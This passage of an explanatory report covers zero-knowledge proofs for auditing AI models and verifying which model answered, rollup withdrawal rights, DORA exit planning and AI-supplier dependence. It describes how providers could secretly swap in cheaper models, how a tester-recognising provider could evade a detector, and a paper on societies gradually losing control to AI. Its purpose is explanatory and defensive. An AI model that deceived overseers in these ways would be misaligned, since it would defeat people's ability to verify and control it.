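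Tests that involve retraining cost more. Measuring how different training inputs would change the recommendations cost $8,456, because the operator has to train the model twice and prove both runs. Checking a set of about 1,000 flower photographs for copies of someone's copyrighted work cost $108. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 with an average of $13 million for auditing the accounts of a large American company, but this understates what ZKAudit would cost on a commercial platform, whose model is vastly larger than their film recommender. ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which some companies would rather hide.

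Proofs of training do not yet scale to large language models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives figures for models of up to 13 billion weights, but it adds up the times of separately measured operations and does not prove a full training run.

### Checking which language model produced an answer

Companies that sell access to language models have a motive to substitute a smaller model, which costs less to run. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways to cheat, including sending requests to a cheaper model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely, dropping the early part of a long conversation and reusing an old answer to a similar question. The customer sees only the text, not how it was produced. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a researcher whose findings about an advertised model may be invalid because a weaker one produced the answers.

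Statistical tests can detect some substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. This leaves a few answers that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write, whereas an honest provider's adjustments, such as changing the randomness of word choice, shift all the answers together. API-TAIL looks for the unlikely answers, and in its tests it detected low rates of substitution with few queries. Like any black-box test, it can fail if the provider recognises the tester, and it cannot prove which model wrote a particular answer.

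A proof could do that, but as recently as April 2026 *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called proofs for models with tens of billions of weights "computationally prohibitive". In November two systems produced such proofs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company released as open-source software. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described the second system, from the company MoonMath.ai. The table compares them with zkLLM, a 2024 system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed. A token is a word or part of a word.

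| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5 |
| Weights | 7 billion | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 32 billion |
| Proving speed | 388 seconds for one run | About 111 tokens a second | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Proof size | 183 kB | 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB |
| Time compared with an ordinary run | Not given | 71 to 93 times | 41 to 50 times |
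| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The FlashProve figures come from Solberg and Song. The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. It does not check random choices between words, and it still passes if a provider cuts a reply short. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where it stops. But each Sable proof leaks a little information about the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, so for now Sable suits customers who pay someone else to run a publicly available model.

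Both systems also change the model slightly. Computers usually run language models with rounded decimals, and the result can depend on the order in which the machine adds them. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so both systems use a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. On two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A provider would have to serve its customers this version, because a proof about a version that nobody uses would bring back the two-model problem.

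Song's system does not change the provider's arithmetic and proves only a random sample of the computation. If half of the work is wrong, each sampled piece has an even chance of exposing it, and the probability that 105 pieces all miss it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. The sample has to be that large because a cheating provider could generate proof after proof until one passed. However, at the default setting, a provider could do just under half of the work wrongly every time and never fail. The system is also currently slow, taking 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights.

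Providers can prove a random sample of their answers instead of all of them. Solberg estimates that a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so a service with a million such requests a day would pay $64,000 a day to prove them all, or $640 to prove 1%. If the provider used a cheaper model for one answer in ten, a random sample of 50 answers would have about a 0.5% chance of missing every substitution. The provider must sign each answer before it learns which ones it has to prove, and someone else must choose the sample.

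### Secure hardware as a cheaper alternative

A provider can also use a chip to show which software its server is running. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into a secure processor. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software being loaded and signs the hash, a step called attestation. The customer's device checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of software that outsiders have been able to examine.

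Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, works on this principle. Apple publishes the software that its servers run and records the hashes in a public log that it can add to but cannot rewrite without detection. The phone encrypts each request so that only a server whose attested software appears in the log can read it. Anthropic describes a similar design in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, intended partly to protect its own model weights.

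Secure hardware avoids most of the computation that a proof requires, because the server runs the model in the ordinary way and signs a statement about its software instead of proving each step of the calculation. An auditor can use the same hardware to test a secret model and get an attestation of which model and tests the server ran.

In return, the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The manufacturer, a government that compelled it, or a thief who obtained its signing key could attest to software that was not running. Attackers have also extracted secrets from supposedly secure chips by measuring their power use or timing. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead, and anyone can check it years later. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) therefore recommends full proofs for occasional audits where the parties don't want to trust a manufacturer,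 and secure hardware where they are willing to. An attestation also only identifies the software, so somebody still has to read the code and check it for a second model.

### A valid proof of a wrong decision

The applicant with 390 points might receive a valid proof even if the unpaid bill on her file belonged to someone with the same name, because the proof confirms only what the formula does with the data the agency supplied. It also would not show that the bill brought her score below the pass mark, so she would still need the explanation that the CJEU says she is owed.

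Australia's government could have proved that every Robodebt calculation followed its averaging rule, but the debts would still have been unlawful. A cryptographic commitment would have shown that the department applied the same rule to everyone, which nobody disputed. Claimants needed to know the rule, and a zero-knowledge proof would have helped the department keep it secret.

A proof can cover fairness only as someone has defined it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, a system that proves a simple model met a fairness constraint during training, without revealing the model or the data. Amsterdam could have used such a proof to show that Smart Check met the city's chosen measure on past cases. The proof would have remained valid after the live pilot went wrong, because it covered only the past cases. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge a related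 weakness in ZKAudit, which cannot detect whether somebody tampered with the training data before the operator committed to it.

A proof also does not cover what people do with the output. A bank can prove a score and then let a manager ignore it for favoured customers, and a platform can prove a ranking and then remove posts by hand. Kroll and colleagues treat procedural regularity as the basis for investigating discrimination and legality. For example, an investigator who finds that a committed model treats women unfairly does not have to show separately that the operator used the same model on everyone whose result it has proved.

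## Blockchain systems that write the right to withdraw into code

Some blockchains already use zero-knowledge proofs to protect customers' money. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep and check, so no single computer can alter it. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, also lets people publish smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and release it only under the conditions in their code. Some of these contracts let customers withdraw their money from a service even if the company that runs it refuses or has disappeared. Anyone can read the code to confirm that the exit exists, but the company can often replace the code.

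### How a rollup works

Ethereum handles only a few dozen transactions a second, and its fees rise when it is busy. A rollup is a cheaper system built on top of it. Its operator collects transactions, processes them on its own computers and posts a compressed record to Ethereum, where anyone can check the transactions (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025, *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*).

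A customer who wants to use 1 ether (Ethereum's currency) on a rollup sends it to a contract on Ethereum called a bridge. The bridge locks the ether, and the rollup credits the customer with the same amount. To withdraw, the customer gives up the credit, and the bridge releases the locked ether.

The bridge therefore needs a way to verify who owns what on the rollup. The operator regularly posts a "state root", a short fingerprint of all the balances. Some rollups attach a zero-knowledge proof that the new balances follow from the transactions. Others, called optimistic rollups, treat the fingerprint as correct unless an outsider proves it wrong within about a week. Withdrawals from these rollups wait until this challenge period ends.

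### Withdrawing when the operator refuses

Customers normally send a withdrawal request to the operator. If the operator ignores it, a customer of an optimistic rollup can proceed like this:

1. The customer sends the request to a contract on Ethereum instead.
2. If the operator still leaves it out, the customer can force it into the rollup's queue after a fixed wait. On Arbitrum One, a large rollup, the wait was originally up to 24 hours, according to Arbitrum.
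3. Someone posts a new fingerprint that reflects the withdrawal, and the challenge period begins. Arbitrum's is about 6.4 days.
4. If nobody proves the fingerprint wrong, the customer shows the bridge that it includes the withdrawal, and collects the money.

On other systems, customers can prove what they own from the last fingerprint the operator posted. IPTF, an Ethereum group that works on privacy for institutions, points out that customers lose any transactions made after that fingerprint. The proof also requires the underlying data. Many rollups post this data to Ethereum in a cheap form that disappears after about 18 days unless someone archives it. Some similar systems never post the data to Ethereum. In the talk *Real state of L2s*, Kiepuszewski complained that many of these systems keep it on something like a "server in the basement".

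### Contracts that the operator can replace

Customers usually send requests to a contract at a fixed address, which passes them to a second contract containing the rules. Whoever controls the first contract can redirect it to one with new rules. Ishmaev and colleagues found that in July 2025, 111 of 129 projects (86%) could do this immediately, with no exit window for customers to leave first.

A forced withdrawal doesn't protect customers if an operator that wants to keep their money can delete the procedure before they use it. Lehman's *Beyond Stage 2* reports that in March 2024 the rollup Blast blocked three addresses from forcing transactions, to stop them withdrawing stolen funds. An operator could use the same power against any other customer.

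The 86% counts projects of every size equally, so it does not show how much money is at risk. Ishmaev and colleagues recorded 32 incidents between 2022 and 2025, and 19 of them were outages or other disruptions of the computers that order transactions, not instant rule changes. They still treat instant rule changes as a high priority, because a single malicious one could take all the funds in a bridge.

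A notice period helps only if it is longer than a withdrawal takes. If an operator gives ten days' notice of a change and withdrawing takes seven, customers have three days to hear about the change, understand it and start a withdrawal.

### L2BEAT's stages

The research group L2BEAT grades rollups by how much their customers must trust the people who run them. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, proposed the idea in 2022. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* sets the requirements, which in simplified form are:

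| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block withdrawals indefinitely | Possibly the operator | Only 75% or more of a security council | Nobody, unless the rules change after the exit window |
| Exit window before a rule change | None required | 7 days, unless the council makes the change | 30 days, unless the change fixes a bug that the contracts themselves have detected |

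A security council is a group of at least eight people or organisations, mostly independent of the operator, who can change the contracts in an emergency. At least 75% must sign, so a council of 12 needs nine signatures. This threshold makes a harmful change hard to push through, but it also lets four of the 12 members stop the council from acting.

L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes how the foundation behind the rollup OP Mainnet could have stolen its users' money. The foundation could switch off public challenges and then post a false fingerprint that gave it everyone's funds. The rollup's security council could reverse this within seven days, but only with 10 of its 13 signatures, so the foundation would have had to bribe four members to do nothing. Since July 2025, L2BEAT's Stage 1 rating has required that a minority of the council can't allow such a theft by failing to act.

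L2BEAT made two further changes to Stage 1 in 2026. In February it announced *New Stage 1 requirements for L2 proving systems*, intended to let every user independently check that a rollup's proof system is correct. In April, as its *Stage 1 update* explains, it cut the minimum challenge period for optimistic rollups from seven days to five, though Stage 2 still requires seven. The old minimum allowed time to respond if a majority of Ethereum's validators conspired to suppress a challenge. L2BEAT decided that this was too strict for Stage 1, where a council that can change the contracts immediately is a more likely danger. The new minimum allows one day to overcome bribery and four to recover from network failures. The shorter period lets users withdraw their money sooner but gives honest challengers less time to stop a theft.

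Rollups can also move down the scale. On 1 June 2026 the rollup Scroll replaced its council, which needed nine of 12 signatures, with an account controlled by its own team that needs three of four. L2BEAT's *Scroll* page now puts the rollup at Stage 0, with no exit window. Scroll's *Governance Update* had argued that the council cost too much for how little it was used. Representatives of the token holders asked in reply who would control the account and why there was no binding vote. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) argues that such a change should have come with at least 30 days' notice.

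Some operators may never want to give up control. In a February 2026 statement, reposted as *Ethereum is scaling*, Buterin mentioned a rollup that might stay at Stage 1 because its customers' regulators require the operator to have final control. That arrangement may suit a bank that can sue the operator, but it offers less protection to someone with a few hundred dollars on the rollup.

### If everyone leaves at once

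Ethereum measures the work a transaction requires in units called gas. It adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, or 7,200 blocks a day, and limits the total gas each block can use. Users pay for each unit of gas in gwei (billionths of an ether), and the price rises when many people want space in a block.

Lehman took Buterin's assumptions for a mass exit: 120,000 gas per withdrawal, a limit of 36 million per block, a price of 100 gwei and ether at $2,500. If Ethereum processed nothing else:

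36,000,000 / 120,000 = 300 withdrawals per block

300 × 7,200 = 2.16 million withdrawals a day

120,000 × 100 gwei = 0.012 ether = $30 per withdrawal

Ethereum has since raised its block gas limit to 60 million, as The Block's *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M* (2025) reported. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Schedules Glamsterdam on Hoodi Testnet for Dec. 15* (2026) listed ether at $1,724 and gas at only 0.37 gwei on 27 November 2026. The table also shows how long three million people would take to withdraw ten assets each, the case Lehman considered.

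| | Lehman's figures | November 2026, quiet day | November 2026, gas at 100 gwei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals per block | 300 | 500 | 500 |
| Withdrawals per day | 2.16 million | 3.6 million | 3.6 million |
| Cost of each | $30 | 8 cents | $21 |
| Time for 30 million | 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Total cost | $900 million | $2.3 million | $621 million |

The price on a quiet day is a poor guide to the price during a mass exit, when customers would bid against one another for space. Even at the higher limit, 30 million withdrawals would not fit into seven days, though they would easily fit into 30 days. In practice, other transactions would take some of the space, and a scare that affected several rollups would make all their customers compete for it.

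Developers plan to raise the gas limit to 200 million, which would allow about 12 million withdrawals a day if each still used 120,000 units of gas. That amount may change, because the upgrade would also alter the gas charged for storing data. Developers postponed a test of the higher limit in October, as Chowdhary (2026) reported in *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim*, and then rescheduled the upgrade's trial for 15 December.

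The last customers to leave an honest rollup should still receive all they are owed, unlike the last sellers in a stock market panic, because the bridge has held their ether throughout. They may pay more for gas, however, and the new rules will apply to them if the exit window closes before they leave.

### Small holdings and assets that exist only on the rollup

Lehman, who co-founded a rival kind of rollup called Facet, argues that even a 30-day exit window protects people poorly. A customer with $15 of a token would lose money by paying $21 to withdraw it. An operator could exploit this by threatening a harmful change and demanding a fee slightly below the cost of leaving. IPTF adds that customers who have no ether on Ethereum itself can't pay for the withdrawal.

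Many customers also have their money tied up in other contracts. Lehman calculates that a 30-day window can shrink to about 23 days if a contract releases someone's tokens once a week. If it releases them once a quarter, the window may close before the next release.

Assets created on the rollup are even harder to rescue, because the bridge holds no original to release. A contract on Ethereum could issue a replacement to everyone who held the token, but buyers might not accept it as the real one. The token's code may also depend on other contracts that exist only on the rollup. For example, a share in a lending pool is worth little without the pool.

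Hayden Adams, who created the trading system Uniswap and its rollup, has replied to similar concerns from Buterin. Adams says people can still withdraw such assets if the rollup fails, and that most new assets belong on rollups because creating them on Ethereum is expensive. Lehman accepts the point about cost but says withdrawal works only in limited cases. Adams's answer is sound for a simple token, whose owners mainly need a reliable list of who held how much, but much weaker for an asset that depends on a working market.

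The problem may affect most of the value on large rollups. *Ethereum Settlement Score (ESS)* estimates that only about 28% of the value on Arbitrum One and Base relied on Ethereum's security in the month it examined. The rest included tokens created on the rollups and assets that arrived through other companies' bridges. L2BEAT's stages do not cover every risk from the companies behind these assets. For example, Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, can freeze its tokens wherever they are, including after a customer has moved them off a rollup.

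Lehman would make the contracts that keep a rollup running impossible to change. Customers who wanted an improved version would move to a new rollup, and the old one would continue for everyone else. The burden of leaving would then fall on people who want a change rather than on those who dislike it. But nobody could repair the old contracts if they had a serious bug.

### How Lido's customers can delay a decision

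A fixed exit window works badly when nobody knows how long leaving will take. Ethereum depends on stakers, who lock up ether as a deposit and earn rewards for helping to run the network. Lido pools customers' ether to stake it and gives them a token, stETH, that represents their share. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on changes to Lido's contracts. When many stakers want to leave Ethereum at once, the queue can last weeks or months, long enough for a hostile majority of LDO holders to change the rules before customers get out.

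Since July 2025 Lido has used a system called dual governance, in which the notice period lengthens as opposition grows. Lido's *Dual Governance 101* explains that a decision normally waits four days after the vote. Customers who object can deposit their stETH in a special contract. Once the deposits reach 1% of the ether staked through Lido, they delay the decision by five days, and the delay grows to 45 days at 10%. If it grows evenly in between, deposits of 5.5% would delay the decision by 25 days.

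During the delay, LDO holders can cancel the decision and the objectors can take back their tokens. If deposits are still at 10% when the delay ends, a "rage quit" begins, and Lido can't carry out any new decisions until the objectors' stake has left.

Under dual governance, preparing to leave is itself a form of complaint, whereas Hirschman feared that exit would weaken voice. It also protects people who have not yet noticed the problem. However, after a rage quit, objectors must wait another 60 to 180 days to collect their ether, according to Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance*, while customers who did nothing face no such wait. Some may therefore rely on others to object.

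The discussion thread for Lido's *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, which runs to mid-2026, doesn't mention customers ever triggering a delay. The threat of a delay may have discouraged harmful proposals, as Lido hopes, or there may have been none to discourage. Nobody has yet shown that enough customers would notice a harmful decision and deposit in time.

Lido also kept a way to switch the system off. Four members of a seven-person emergency committee can activate an emergency mode, and five can then return full control to LDO holders. This power was due to expire on 20 June 2026. Lido proposed extending it for a year, partly because AI tools were finding bugs in audited code faster, including weaknesses in Lido's own code. All seven committee members agreed to continue.

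### The walkaway test and urgent repairs

Buterin has proposed a "walkaway test", which a system passes if it would keep working after its developers walked away. In December 2025, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* proposed a version for rollups, under which users must be able to withdraw even if the security council never acts again.

Starknet would have failed the test because, if its operator stopped working, it relied on three of the council's 12 members to run the software that produces its proofs, which requires a lot of equipment and coordination. L2BEAT would prefer that anyone could take over. A counter-proposal in the same discussion argued that the test belonged at Stage 2, and that forced transactions are too slow anyway for trades that must happen within seconds.

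Preventing developers from stepping in also prevents them from fixing bugs. In August 2024, a bug in OP Mainnet's system for challenging false fingerprints led its foundation to fall back on fingerprints from a trusted party. In February 2026, Scroll urgently replaced its proof-checking contract because of a bug. A 30-day notice period would have left each bug unfixed for a month and might have revealed it to thieves.

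Whether a rollup should keep a council with emergency powers depends on whether bugs or misuse of those powers pose the greater risk. Suppose the rollup's new code has a 5% chance each year of a disastrous bug that the council could fix in time, and the council has a 1% chance of being corrupted or hacked. Customers are safer with the council. If years of use reduce the risk from bugs to 0.5%, they are safer without it. In practice, both numbers are guesses, often made by the people who hold the emergency powers.

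Councils can also be slow. L2BEAT found that Arbitrum's council, whose members check proposals carefully, usually takes at least 24 hours to act. L2BEAT recommends letting operators trigger a pause that expires automatically. Like a stock market's circuit breaker, the pause temporarily stops customers from leaving. It gives the council time to check a repair, and because it expires, the operator can't use it to keep customers' money.

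Frequent repairs can introduce new bugs. In autumn 2026 L2BEAT began scoring projects by how long their critical code has gone unchanged. Scroll last changed its critical code on 22 September, and its score of 52% means that about half of all recorded exploits of code bugs hit code newer than Scroll's, at most 11 weeks old. Waiting before a routine change can therefore make customers safer as well as give them time to leave.

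Unchanged code can stop working when the system beneath it changes. Ethereum's next upgrade will alter the gas charged for some operations, and the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) warns that a small share of contracts may break or work less well without updates. Basis Desk puts the number of contracts with problems at about 15,000. Users can avoid most failures by allowing more gas for each transaction. If that does not help and nobody can update the contract, users may need to withdraw their assets before the upgrade.

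## Banks, governments and users that depend on an outside AI supplier

A bank that runs its fraud checks on another company's computers relies on its contract and its own preparations. It has no equivalent of the code that, in some rollups, lets customers withdraw their money without the operator's help. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has dictated part of such contracts. It gives banks, insurers and other financial firms the right to audit suppliers of critical technology, and requires the firms to have a tested plan for leaving those suppliers.

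Suppliers cause many of the problems that DORA is meant to limit. The first annual report under DORA attributed a third of financial firms' technology failures to outside companies (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

### What an exit plan contains

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires a bank's contract for a critical service to give the bank, its chosen auditor and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The bank must be able to end the contract if, for example, the supplier seriously breaks the law or shows weaknesses in how it manages risk. The supplier must then keep the service running long enough for the bank to move.

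The bank also needs an exit plan. It must identify alternatives and work out how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house, without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of its service to customers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) also requires the plan to cover long interruptions, failed service and an unexpected end to the contract. The plan must be realistic and have a timetable that fits the contract's exit terms, and the bank must test it regularly.

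Suppose a bank uses a supplier's language model to read customers' messages and flag possible fraud. In its exit plan, the bank might name a second model and keep its instructions and test cases in a form that works with both. To test the plan, staff could run last month's messages through the second model and count the frauds it misses. If switching takes 90 days and the contract guarantees only 60 days of continued service, the bank has to switch faster or renegotiate.

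### Why large suppliers resist individual audits

Suppose a cloud company serves 2,000 financial firms, and each sends auditors for three days a year. The company would host 6,000 days of audits a year, or about 16 audits on any given day. The auditors would be inspecting buildings and machines that also hold other customers' data. DORA lets a firm and its supplier agree on another form of assurance where an inspection would affect other clients' rights.

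Banks can also use a pooled audit, in which several customers of the same supplier inspect it together or appoint one auditor. If the 2,000 firms formed groups of 50, the company would host 40 audits a year. Even if each lasted 15 days, the total would be 600 days, a tenth as many. A group can also afford specialists whom a small bank could not hire. But a pooled audit mainly examines what the customers have in common, so it may miss a fault in how one bank has set up the service. If the shared auditor overlooks a weakness, the whole group remains unaware of it.

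Suppliers may offer certificates or their own audit reports instead. Under the European Commission's rules, a bank may use these, but it must not rely on them alone over time and must keep the right to carry out individual and pooled audits. The bank remains legally responsible for the service whatever the auditor concludes.

### The 19 critical suppliers

Some suppliers serve so many financial firms that the EU's three financial supervisors oversee them directly. The supervisors chose the first group using the records that firms must keep of their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They considered how much damage a failure would do, how important the supplier's customers were and how easily those customers could replace it. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies:

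- **Cloud and business software:** Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and IBM
- **Data centres and telecoms:** Equinix, InterXion, Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange
- **IT services and consulting:** Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services
- **Financial data and software:** Bloomberg, LSEG Data and Risk, and Fidelity National Information Services

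The supervisors can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. Suppliers pay yearly fees for this oversight but, unlike social media platforms under the Digital Services Act, cannot choose who does it. A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily turnover for at most six months, which adds up to a maximum of about 0.5% of a year's turnover.

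The penalty does not apply to a supplier that refuses to follow a recommendation. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) explains that supervisors can publicise the refusal and, as a last resort, banks may have to suspend or end their use of the service. The strength of that threat depends on the banks' exit plans. If hundreds of banks could not function without the supplier, the supplier would know that regulators would hesitate to make them leave.

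Supervisors also have less power outside the EU, where they can inspect premises only if the supplier consents and the local authorities do not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control European regulators would have over American cloud companies.

The list includes no specialist AI developer, although Google and Microsoft supply AI models as well as cloud services. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said specialist developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Some developers had expressed interest in joining the regime, but there was no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) linked the idea of direct oversight to banks' growing dependence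 on these companies. Designation would let supervisors examine the reliability of the service, a narrower task than auditing how a developer tests its models for danger.

A bank may depend on an AI developer it has no contract with, because its software vendor uses the developer's model. If the bank's fallback vendor uses the same model, an outage at the developer will disrupt both vendors' services. The European Central Bank has advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to plan fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

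### Switching cloud provider under the Data Act

DORA obliges banks to plan an exit, and the EU's Data Act makes it easier for any cloud customer to leave. Since September 2025, a customer has been able to leave with no more than two months' notice. The provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it explains why 30 days is technically impossible. The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

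Cloud companies have often charged customers to move their data out. The Data Act already limits switching charges to what the switch costs the provider, and bans them from 12 January 2027. Providers of basic computing power and storage must also help the customer get comparable results from the same kind of service elsewhere. Other providers must generally let customers export their data in a common machine-readable format.

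These rules do not make every service portable. A bank that has paid an AI company to adapt a model can take the examples it supplied for training, but probably not the adapted weights, which contain the company's own technology. The bank would have to adapt another model and repeat the testing. Free data transfer removes only a small part of the cost of switching.

### The Pentagon leaves Anthropic

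In 2026 the US Department of Defense tried to leave Anthropic, an AI supplier it used on classified networks. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that depended on them, like the Pentagon, six months to phase them out. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts defence contractors' use of its products.

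Six months is far longer than most customers in this section had, but replacing Claude was also harder than changing an office chatbot. A replacement needed security approval for classified networks. Contractors had to connect the software they had built around Claude to another model and check that it still worked. A model that does well on general tests may still misread a particular kind of intelligence report that its predecessor handled properly.

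The Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic without designating it a supply chain risk. The designation also discouraged other customers, and Anthropic challenged it in court. The government had used two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, which had opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

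The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Pentagon could address part of this concern with an audit that uses a cryptographic fingerprint to check that nobody has changed the approved model on its network. The check would not show how the original training might affect the model's answers or settle who should decide what the military may do with the model.

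### The order that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, by contrast, customers had no time to prepare. Anthropic disabled two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer in order to comply with a US government national-security order, according to Blockchain Commons, which promotes user-controlled technology. The disruption was minor because the models were only days old and Anthropic's other models kept working. Anthropic has since released successors to both.

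The same order could have done much more harm a year later, because customers would have built products on the models. A contract with a 60-day transition period would not have helped, since a company that must obey the government at once cannot keep serving its customers. European banks are supposed to plan for a contract ending unexpectedly, and an order from a foreign government could realistically cause that.

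Blockchain Commons argues that people should own their models and hardware so that nobody can switch them off. A downloaded model does provide this exit, and its owner can inspect the weights, which most customers of a commercial service cannot do. But the owner has to pay for the hardware, repair faults and keep the system secure. Many organisations would find it more practical to keep a downloaded model as a fallback and test it on their most urgent tasks. Even if it is less capable than their usual model, it could keep them running for a few weeks.

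### The users who wanted to keep GPT-4o

Individual users rarely negotiate a transition period. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had been the default model for 451 days. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after users protested, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 public posts on X with the protest's hashtag, #keep4o, and used a language model to sort them by subject, reason and demand. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with the model and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. About 2% of the posts with enough content to classify were mainly about alternatives. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, 42% called for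 it to keep the model available, and about 1% sought compensation or a similar remedy.

The people who posted could have switched to rival chatbots, but many did not regard a rival as a replacement because they valued the way one model talked to them and the habits they had built around it. They are not typical of ChatGPT's users, since only supporters were likely to use the hashtag, and the average account posted about ten times. The sorting is also provisional, because Wu has so far checked its reliability only for the reasons, on a sample of 200 posts.

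The protest succeeded the first time and failed the second. OpenAI may have had good reasons for retiring the model. It had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering, and it said GPT-5 had reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. But an abrupt end could itself harm people who relied on GPT-4o for support, and longer notice would have given them more time to adjust.

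Users could not always tell which model they were talking to even while GPT-4o was available. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive, whatever the user had selected. The newest fixed copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI offers developers dates from November 2024, so a researcher cannot rerun a conversation from late 2025 on the model that produced it. Keeping old versions available to auditors would solve this problem without requiring a company to offer them to everyone.

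### Few AI products document an export setting

Users who leave an AI product often have no obvious way to take their conversations, saved preferences and other data with them. In October 2026, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues examined the documents that 18 companies publish about 30 AI products (*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, 2026). The documents described a setting for exporting data in only five of the products, and a way to delete it in 27.

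The number of products with an export feature may be higher, because Kochar and colleagues looked at documents from the United States and could have missed settings that appear only after logging in or only in other countries. For 20 of the products, people could also make a formal privacy request, and EU law gives them a right to a portable copy of much of the data they supplied. But a request can take weeks, and a file of old conversations is of limited use if no other product can read it. Even a product that can read it may respond differently to the same history.

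### When nobody is left to do the work

A contract can guarantee time to leave and the return of the data, but it cannot guarantee that anyone still knows how to do the work. Suppose a bank employs 100 analysts who each review 40 fraud alerts a day, or 4,000 in total. It buys software to do the job and keeps ten analysts. If the software stops, they can review 400 alerts a day, and the other 3,600 pile up:

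3,600 × 90 = 324,000 unreviewed alerts

The backlog would reach that size if the bank needed 90 working days to hire and train replacements. The restored team of 100 could then only keep up with new alerts, so it would never clear the old ones. A second supplier that could take over in five days would limit the backlog to 18,000 alerts, unless it had failed for the same reason as the first.

If the bank kept 30 analysts instead of ten, they could review the 1,200 most serious alerts each day during an outage. At €60,000 each, the extra 20 would cost €1.2 million a year. In normal times, the analysts could review a random sample of alerts without seeing the software's answers. This would keep them in practice for an outage and let the bank estimate how often the software was wrong.

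DORA is only a partial safeguard. The European Commission's rules require banks to keep enough skill to oversee their suppliers, but someone can understand a supplier's performance reports without being able to do the supplier's job. An exit plan that relies on returning to manual work is realistic only if the people named in it have done that work recently. Amsterdam could drop Smart Check easily because its caseworkers still screened applications by hand. If Smart Check had fully replaced manual screening five years earlier, the city might have had no one who could still do it.

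### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to whole societies. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more of these roles, that need weakens. A company that insists on human staff may lose business to one that does not, and a government that raises its revenue from AI companies can more easily ignore people who no longer earn taxable wages. Companies that gain wealth and power this way can then press for laws that suit them. People could lose control without any AI system rebelling, and each step may look reasonable to whoever takes it.

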